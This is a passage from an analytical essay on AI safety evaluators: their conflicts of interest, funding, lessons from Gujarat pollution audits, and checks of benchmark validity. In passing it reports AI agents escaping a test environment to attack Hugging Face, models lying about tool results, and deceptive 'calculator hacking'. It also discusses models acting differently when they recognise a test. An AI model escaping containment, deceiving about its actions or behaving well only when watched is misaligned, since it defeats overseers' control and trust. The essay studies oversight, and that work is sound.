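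Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to their letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

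OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They gave no details because, they said, the company generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation.

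Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a disclosure rule, and a company can also use such a rule as a pretext for dismissal. OpenAI said it remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalizing their contracts, which it signed in November. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It did not withdraw completely, though they can cite the narrower terms as evidence of a partial retreat.

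The dismissals can affect later evaluations even if OpenAI was right. Suppose four employees know about an incident that never reached the logs, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of telling an evaluator. The evaluator then has a 76 per cent chance of hearing about it. If worry about their jobs lowers each person's chance to 10 per cent, the evaluator's chance falls to 34 per cent. The evaluator would notice only that fewer people had raised problems, which could also mean there were fewer problems.

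A list of approved contacts might reassure the people on it, because they know the company wants them to talk, but it does little for a junior employee who isn't on it and has seen something worrying. METR's October proposal asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help more if staff trusted that the company wouldn't find out what they had said.

### Two reports with the same conclusion

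An evaluator often has to accept limits it would rather not have. Readers can allow for them only if they know about them.

Suppose two evaluators, at two companies, each publish the sentence "We found no serious attempt by an AI agent to escape monitoring this year." The first could search all the logs and interview anyone, so it had a 90 per cent chance of finding such an attempt if there was one. The second saw only logs that the company had selected and spoke only to approved staff, so its chance was 30 per cent. Before reading either report, a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such an attempt happened at each company.

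By Bayes' theorem, the first report lowers that chance to about 2 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) is 0.024. The second lowers it only to about 15 per cent. If neither evaluator can disclose its limits and the reader doesn't know which had better access, the reader's best estimate for both companies is about 9 per cent. The reader then trusts the second company too much and the first too little. The first company also gets no credit for opening its records, which gives it less reason to do so again.

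The percentages are invented, and real evaluators rarely know their chance of finding a problem. They can still report facts that help readers judge it roughly, such as who chose the logs and how many requests for access the company refused. Transluce plans to document its evaluation conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare the conditions behind different reports.

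An evaluator can disclose only the limits it knows about. Transluce can report that OpenAI refused to show it a file, but it won't ask for a file it doesn't know exists. Broad access and conversations with staff therefore help an evaluator describe the gaps in its work as well as fill them.

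## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator may have a reason to go easy on a developer even if it discloses every limit on its access, because the developer usually picks the evaluator, decides whether to invite it back, and controls the access it needs. Sometimes the developer also pays the evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules to protect evaluators.

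### How an honest evaluator can favour the company

Suppose five honest evaluators read the same evidence about a model, and two would call the risk acceptable while three would not. If the company picked one at random, it would have a 40 per cent chance of a favourable verdict. If it had read their earlier reports, it could hire one of the two lenient evaluators and be almost sure of a favourable verdict. The evaluator's report would still be honest, but readers would see only the opinion that the company selected.

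The hope of being hired again can affect an evaluator's judgment. A risk assessment involves many small decisions that could reasonably go either way, such as whether to call a gap in monitoring "significant" or which finding to put in the summary. An evaluator who wants another contract can make a defensible choice each time and still produce a more favorable report than one who doesn't care about being rehired.

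Evaluators who take no money may still need the company's goodwill. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Although they stood by their findings, their wish to keep future incidents open to outside investigation gave them a reason to soften the report, as a fee would have. They had also relied on OpenAI's cooperation throughout, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data.

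Anthropic's tiers of access create a similar pressure. The company told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve a new evaluator's reports while the two establish a working relationship. NDTV reports that SecureBio, for example, is reviewing a company that will then consider whether to give it more access and freedom to publish.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the plant and the state regulator.

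The rules already allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

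Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, they randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
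- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

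Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at some plants still under the old system. The auditors there did not know this could happen, so the researchers could compare how truthful auditors were under each system.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The reforms lowered that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Auditors under the old system also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the backcheck readings, on average. Under the new system, their readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, equal to at least half of that gap.

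The researchers also measured emissions about six months after the last audit visits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' work under the two systems and found that the same firm reported more truthfully on plants that had not hired it. The results therefore do not depend on the new system having attracted more honest firms.

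The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had reason to think that each part needed the others. Without backchecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Backchecks alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting work. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, but the researchers did not randomize it separately.

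### What carries over to AI evaluation

The comparison within firms is the most useful result for AI. If the same people report differently depending on who hired them, a good reputation alone does not show that an evaluator's conflict of interest is harmless. Readers also need to know who chose the evaluator and what it could lose.

However, the experiment mostly measured plain misreporting, whereas the main danger in AI evaluation may be an honest evaluator who gives the company too much benefit of the doubt. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Changing who pays might reduce this kind of bias less than it reduces false readings. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

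Backchecks, in which a second team checks the first evaluator's work, apply only partly to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later with the same equipment. In AI, it can rerun a benchmark, read another sample of monitoring logs, or check whether a company's filters covered all its traffic, but it can't check a judgment about catastrophic risk by repeating a measurement.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does little to show which evaluator's estimate is more accurate. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a developer's models at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 2 per cent. If the yearly chance stays constant, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 per cent under the first estimate and 82 per cent under the second. Ten such years would favour the first estimate by odds of only about 1.2 to 1, even though the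 second is 20 times as high.

A second evaluator could instead judge the same evidence, and a large disagreement would be worth investigating. But it would be a mistake to copy Gujarat's accuracy bonus and pay evaluators more when they agree. Each would then gain by guessing what the other would say, and an evaluator who noticed something unusual would lose money by reporting it.

Gujarat's plants also had a strong reason to respond to truthful audits. The regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. A developer that receives a bad report under a voluntary scheme may lose customers or be embarrassed, but nobody has to act on the findings. Better incentives for AI evaluators might therefore make their reports more accurate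 without making companies much safer.

Finally, more auditors in Gujarat wanted to join the new system than the researchers needed, even though plants could not refuse the auditor they were assigned. By contrast, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes AI companies as seeking help from a handful of small groups.

### METR's donors and Accenture's fees

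Anthropic's two best-documented evaluators have very different financial relationships with the company. The table compares them with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What else the evaluator could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Future audits |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | A bonus for accuracy, in the second year |
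| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Access and free use of models |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its parent company's business with Anthropic |

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, but it does accept free model access and tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would affect all of that work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's funds come from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

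METR has not had full control over what it writes, even when working without pay. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Personal ties could still make an evaluator more lenient towards a company it likes, or stricter if the two share a fear of powerful AI. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once, which is some evidence that it isn't simply protecting the company. This doesn't show what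 METR would have written without those ties.

Accenture has a much more direct conflict because Anthropic will pay for its work directly. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team led by Faculty would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Both Anthropic and Accenture expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with a dedicated Accenture practice built around its Claude models and training on them for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, the finding might hurt sales by another part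 of Accenture, even if Anthropic paid the evaluation fee in full and never complained.

Research on credit ratings suggests that other business can matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because companies that bring in a lot of business may differ in other ways, but it fits the concern about Accenture.

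### The open letter and Anthropic's defence

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 200 had signed it by October. According to AFP, the signatories wanted these evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and set three minimum conditions: an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Reuters reports that they also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

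Under the letter's conditions, as AFP quotes them, a developer may pay an evaluator a fixed fee that does not depend on its findings, so Anthropic's direct funding of Faculty does not by itself break them. The joint business group, with 30,000 trained staff and a dedicated practice, is almost certainly significant enough to do so. The payment condition does not cover repeat business, so an evaluator's fee can be fixed in advance while its next contract still depends on whether the client was happy with the last report.

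Anthropic set a different standard in its October update, where it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also ruled out financial or operational dependence on that company, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. A large consulting firm with many other clients could plausibly meet that standard, because it would survive without Anthropic. But a firm can lose a lot from a bad report even if its survival doesn't depend on the client, so the letter's condition on commercial business is the better test of that conflict.

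Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, but argued that the work was too important and urgent to wait for one. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Its agreement with Accenture isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

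Anthropic also thinks Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. That is a reasonable argument for some kinds of testing, such as looking for failures in office work, but it is less relevant to testing whether a model could undermine its developer's controls.

The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator directly, but not why it chose a business partner over a firm that doesn't sell services built on Claude. Anthropic might reply that few such firms could supply enough qualified people quickly, and a company of Accenture's size can probably expand faster than a small nonprofit. Using several evaluators with different funding also lets readers compare their findings. If Faculty and METR examined the same question and only Faculty found no problem, readers would have a reason to ask why. Readers can't compare them this way when the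 two study different subjects.

### Promises and proposed duties

The White House Accord is voluntary and leaves most of these questions open. Its six signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the one-page document does not set out how to conduct the reviews, according to Reuters. A company could therefore choose an evaluator, pay it and negotiate its terms while claiming to have kept the promise. Donald Trump, who signed the Accord with the companies, has called it "morally binding", but a moral obligation does not give an evaluator the power to demand documents.

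The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator, so the code makes outside testing more likely but doesn't prevent a company from picking a lenient evaluator.

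A proposed US bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have outside experts judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed the bill partly because it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A legal duty to commission audits created a similar market in Gujarat, where competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. If developers still choose and pay their evaluators, a legal requirement can produce many more evaluations without making them more honest.

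### Remedies when evaluators are scarce

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, recommend requiring evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and standardising the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also want people to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs, in either direction, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

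Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce because it doesn't exclude anyone. It would let readers discount a report by a company's business partner, though they would have to guess by how much. A ban on payments that depend on the findings would exclude few evaluators, but those hoping for future work would still have a reason to please the company.

A plan published by Tech Policy Press would go further by having a pooled fund select and pay the evaluators. Leading companies could afford their contributions of about $10 million to $50 million, which are roughly 0.05 per cent of the capital spending that the plan attributes to them. By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion with Accenture over five years, an average of $200 million a year, though that money is for building capacity as well as for evaluations.

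The fund's rules would matter as much as its size. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked a report could threaten to stop paying. If the contributors controlled the board, they could use it to favour lenient evaluators. A compulsory levy and a board with no developers on it would reduce both risks. Even then, evaluators would still need each company's cooperation to see its records.

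Having a public body assign evaluators would stop companies from choosing their own, as random assignment did in Gujarat. But this works best when many evaluators are qualified. Suppose ten organisations could competently assess a frontier developer, but three have significant business with it, two others employ people who recently left it, and another two are already working inside a competitor. If the rules exclude all seven, three remain, and if two of those are busy, the public body can assign only one.

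Companies' concern for their secrets could further reduce the supply of evaluators. Reuters describes a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would also make an evaluator more dependent on that developer, since it could not replace lost access with work elsewhere. Clubic describes a less restrictive arrangement, in which METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This protects confidential information without tying all of METR to one developer.

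Auditor rotation has a weaker record than its popularity might suggest. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the plant also chose the next auditor. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the 2002 reforms did not include it. If a public body appointed evaluators, rotation could stop them from growing too close to a developer, but it would also mean losing knowledge that takes time to build, such as which records exist.

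While most of the expertise is inside the companies, as the Fortune commentary says it is, a two-year cooling-off period before former employees can evaluate any developer would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. A narrower rule could bar them only from evaluating their former employer. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer next year would still have a reason to please it now. A rule against accepting such a job soon after an evaluation would address this, but it might make evaluators harder to recruit.

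Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They would model it on the organisation that supervises the auditors of US public companies. Such a body could provide the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's backchecks by repeating some tests and having other experts review the evidence behind a sample of judgments. Developers would not choose which assessments it checked. However, it would need its own experts, and hiring them would leave fewer people to carry out evaluations.

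Because qualified evaluators are scarce, it makes sense to introduce the remedies in stages. Disclosure, fixed fees and a ban on evaluating business partners could start immediately, since most of the small nonprofits could already comply. Pooled funding could then pay to train more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations form consortia when none has all the expertise needed. Random assignment and longer cooling-off periods would become more practical as the number of qualified evaluators grew. Waiting risks letting developers train and fund much of the new workforce themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned, according to AFP, that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

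## Checking measures against what happens in use

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still use a poor measure, and one way to detect this is to compare the measure's results with later events. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts what happens in use. A test of whether models help with fraud has predictive validity if the models that give the most help in the test also give real fraudsters the most help.

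People who build and use benchmarks rarely compare the results with what happens in use, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026). It covers 28 documented uses of AI in education, health care and software engineering, in which systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

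*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model causes. Wang and colleagues compared agent-safety benchmarks with outside criteria, but acknowledge that those criteria were also stand-ins for real harm.

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about the gap between their tests' intended usefulness and their usefulness in practice. One difficulty was getting raters to agree on what counts as safe. This also makes it hard to measure harm in real use, because an evaluator can't count harmful answers if raters disagree about which answers are harmful.

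### Forecast first, outcome later

To check a measure, an evaluator first chooses an outcome and writes down how to count it, for example the number of replies per 100,000 that help with a scam in the three months after a model's release. The evaluator also settles the test, the scoring and the forecast in advance. After three months, someone counts the outcome in the same way for every model. The evaluator compares the count with the forecast and with a simpler forecast, such as that the new model will behave like the last one. If the test's forecast is no more accurate than the simpler one, the evaluator revises or retires the test.

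It matters that evaluators choose the outcome before they check a test against it, because an evaluator who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one that fits. If a test predicts nothing and the evaluator compares it with 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

A test can also look less useful than it is, because developers may hold back the models that score worst, and then nobody learns how those models would have behaved in use. Suppose a test's correlation with later behaviour is 0.6 across all models, but the developer releases only the half that scores better. If scores are normally distributed, the correlation among the released models falls to about 0.41.

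If a bad score leads the company to fix the fault before release, the harm never happens and the score looks like a false alarm. Evaluators therefore need a record of what the company changed after it saw the result.

### The July grades and the breaches of 2026

The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a rough check of a company rating against later events, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The index ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, crediting its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

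California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. An evaluator would also need the date of each incident, because one from before 3 June cannot be used to test a forecast based on evidence up to that day.

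The six Risk Assessment indicators cover tests for dangerous abilities, how hard the company tries to bring those abilities out, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review, outside testing and bug bounties. A company could do well on all six and still run its tests in an environment that agents can escape from, so an escape at OpenAI would not by itself show that the Institute was wrong about the company.

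The indicator most relevant to the July attack, on internal monitoring and control, is part of the Existential Safety domain, where OpenAI had a D+ and no company did better. The Institute had also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before deploying them widely within the company. A critic could cite the C+ for Risk Assessment as evidence that the Index failed, and a defender could cite the D+ as evidence that it worked, but both would be choosing the grade after learning the outcome.

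A comparison across companies is misleading too. KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came first, second and fourth in the July Index. Only 2 of the 84 possible groups of three from the nine companies rank that high or higher, so if breaches were unrelated to grades, the chance of this result would be 2.4 per cent, or 4.8 per cent after doubling to allow for a pattern in either direction. A careless analyst could therefore report that better grades predict more break-ins and call the result statistically significant.

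The finding would be worthless, partly because the companies had unequal chances to have an incident. A company that runs many hacking tests with its safeguards off earns marks for thorough testing, but each test gives an agent a chance to escape. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it experiments with models. Running models without protections is dangerous if the test environment is weak, but testers often have to do it to find out what a model can do. A company that skips such tests avoids the risk of a breach during them, and the Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities.

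Companies also differ in how many of their incidents they notice. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If the agents had broken into a less watchful organisation, OpenAI might have had nothing to disclose.

Finally, the public hears only about incidents that someone reports. The figure California obtained was higher than both the number OpenAI had made public and the number outside researchers had found. It came out after a state investigation in which the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the attorney general said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. Until every company has answered the same questions, a ranking by number of incidents will partly reflect which companies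 investigators have questioned. OpenAI similarly complained that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

The invented figures below combine these three effects.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs during tests | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Escapes per 1,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Actual escapes | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the company notices | 90% | 30% |
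| Share of those that it discloses | All | One third |
| Escapes the public hears about | 90 | 10 |

Company B is five times worse at controlling its agents, but appears to have had a ninth as many escapes. Dividing by the number of runs still makes B look better, with 0.5 disclosed escapes per 1,000 runs against 0.9 for A. This comparison penalizes companies for being open about their incidents, as a rating can.

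The July attack supports a narrower conclusion, that a company can lead its competitors in testing for dangerous abilities and still fail badly at containing the models it tests. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but it can't show how often the two occur together. A rater could add an indicator for containment and ask every company how many times an agent left its test environment, out of how many runs, and who noticed first.

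### Too few companies to validate a grade

Even with better incident data, there would be too few companies to reliably detect a moderate correlation between grades and harm. If an evaluator ranks nine companies by grade and again by harm, Spearman's rank correlation must reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With eight companies, as in the December 2025 edition, it must reach about 0.74.

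A grade could be quite useful and still fall short of a 0.70 correlation with later safety. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine companies would reach 0.70 only a fifth to a quarter of the time. To detect the link four times out of five, an evaluator would need about 30 companies, but there are fewer than 30 frontier developers. Repeating the study each year helps less than it seems to, because grading the same nine companies twice does not produce 18 independent cases. If several companies have no known incidents, they tie for first place, which further weakens the comparison.

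Measures of a single behaviour don't have this problem, because a popular model writes many replies. Suppose an evaluator checks 100,000 replies from each of two models and finds a certain kind of false claim 50 times in one set and 75 times in the other. The standard error of the difference is √(50 + 75), or about 11, so the gap of 25 is statistically significant. Evaluators can therefore check some of the measures that make up a rating even when they can't check the overall grade.

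### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most detailed test of this kind comes from a developer, OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses conversations with one model to forecast how the next will behave. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

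Another model, acting as a grader, counts how many of the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about what a tool returned. These rates are the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

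OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a median error factor of about 1.5 across the 20 categories, about the same as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. These medians are not in the paper but were calculated from the forecasts and measured rates that Williams and colleagues publish. Their statistical test found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall.

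The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes, because copying the old rate always predicts no change. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. But it forecast that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000. The rate rose to 35, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real product, and they expect to reduce those differences.

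OpenAI's existing test uses "challenging prompts", messages from real users that had led earlier models to misbehave. When a rate of misbehavior in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. That comparison overstates the simulation's usefulness, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the challenging prompts in 9.

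OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues add that they filed the first forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. The table shows how likely a result at least as favourable to the simulation would be if the simulation had no real advantage.

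| Version of the forecasts | Compared with the previous model's rates | Compared with challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not beat either alternative at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The researchers say the last result, 0.047, should not count as confirmation. They also published corrections that made the simulation look worse, which is a reason to trust their other figures.

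One clear advantage of the method over ordinary tests is that it is harder to recognise as a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked to tell tests from real use, classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, but it recognised almost every sample from traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be much less likely to behave well in the simulation.

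OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including even one case. On a service with a billion conversations a month, the same fault would occur about 100 times a month. The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to count. The researchers assumed that their automated search would find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, so they could rule out new kinds only above a rate of about one in 35,000.

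These limits exclude most of the events that worry evaluators of catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running on experimental models and had escaped from OpenAI's research environment, so a forecast based on ChatGPT conversations would have been of little use. The team did try the method on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using coding agents, with another model imitating the tools so that the new agent couldn't damage real systems. A model used to distinguish the imitation from the original was right about half the time, no better than guessing. This suggests the approach could extend to agents inside a company, but the test measured how realistic the imitation was, not whether the forecasts would be accurate.

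The same grader also produces the forecast and the outcome. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real conversations too, and the two rates will agree. The study therefore shows how well the grader's results in simulation predict its results in real conversations, not how well they predict harm. An outside check would need people, or at least a different grader, to label a sample of real conversations.

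### What an outsider could check

OpenAI produced this evidence about its own models, using conversations that outsiders can't read. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could produce similar evidence with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to choose the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

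Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw reasoning either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for categories such as lying and concealment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' because it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

An outside evaluator could use WildChat to publish a dated forecast of how often a behaviour will occur in real use of each developer's next model. Checking the forecast would be harder, because only the developer can measure the actual rate. Either an evaluator working inside the company would have to measure it, or developers would have to agree to publish rates for a few named behaviours some weeks after each release.

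### A drift check for one benchmark

OpenAI's challenging prompts are a good example of how to check a benchmark for drift, because Williams and colleagues publish the benchmark's results beside the rates in real use for four successive models. The test can drift because it consists of past failures, and once a developer has trained its models to avoid those, new failures can appear elsewhere.

The evaluator first chooses an outcome. Here it is the number of replies per 100,000 in real use that break OpenAI's rules in each of nine categories, such as harassment or help with violent crime. For each new model, the evaluator then calculates the rank correlation, across the nine categories, between the test results and the rates in real use, and counts how often the test correctly showed whether a rate had gone up or down. The figures below are calculated from the published data and are not in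 the paper.

| Model | Correlation between test and real use | Directions of change the test got right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | No earlier model |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.39 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 7 of 9 |

The correlation shows no sign of steady decline, but nine categories provide as little information as nine companies. The rough 95 per cent interval is −0.4 to 0.85 for the lowest correlation and 0.2 to 0.95 for the highest. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 would be well within the range of chance with nine categories, but statistically significant if the evaluator divided the prompts into 60 narrower topics.

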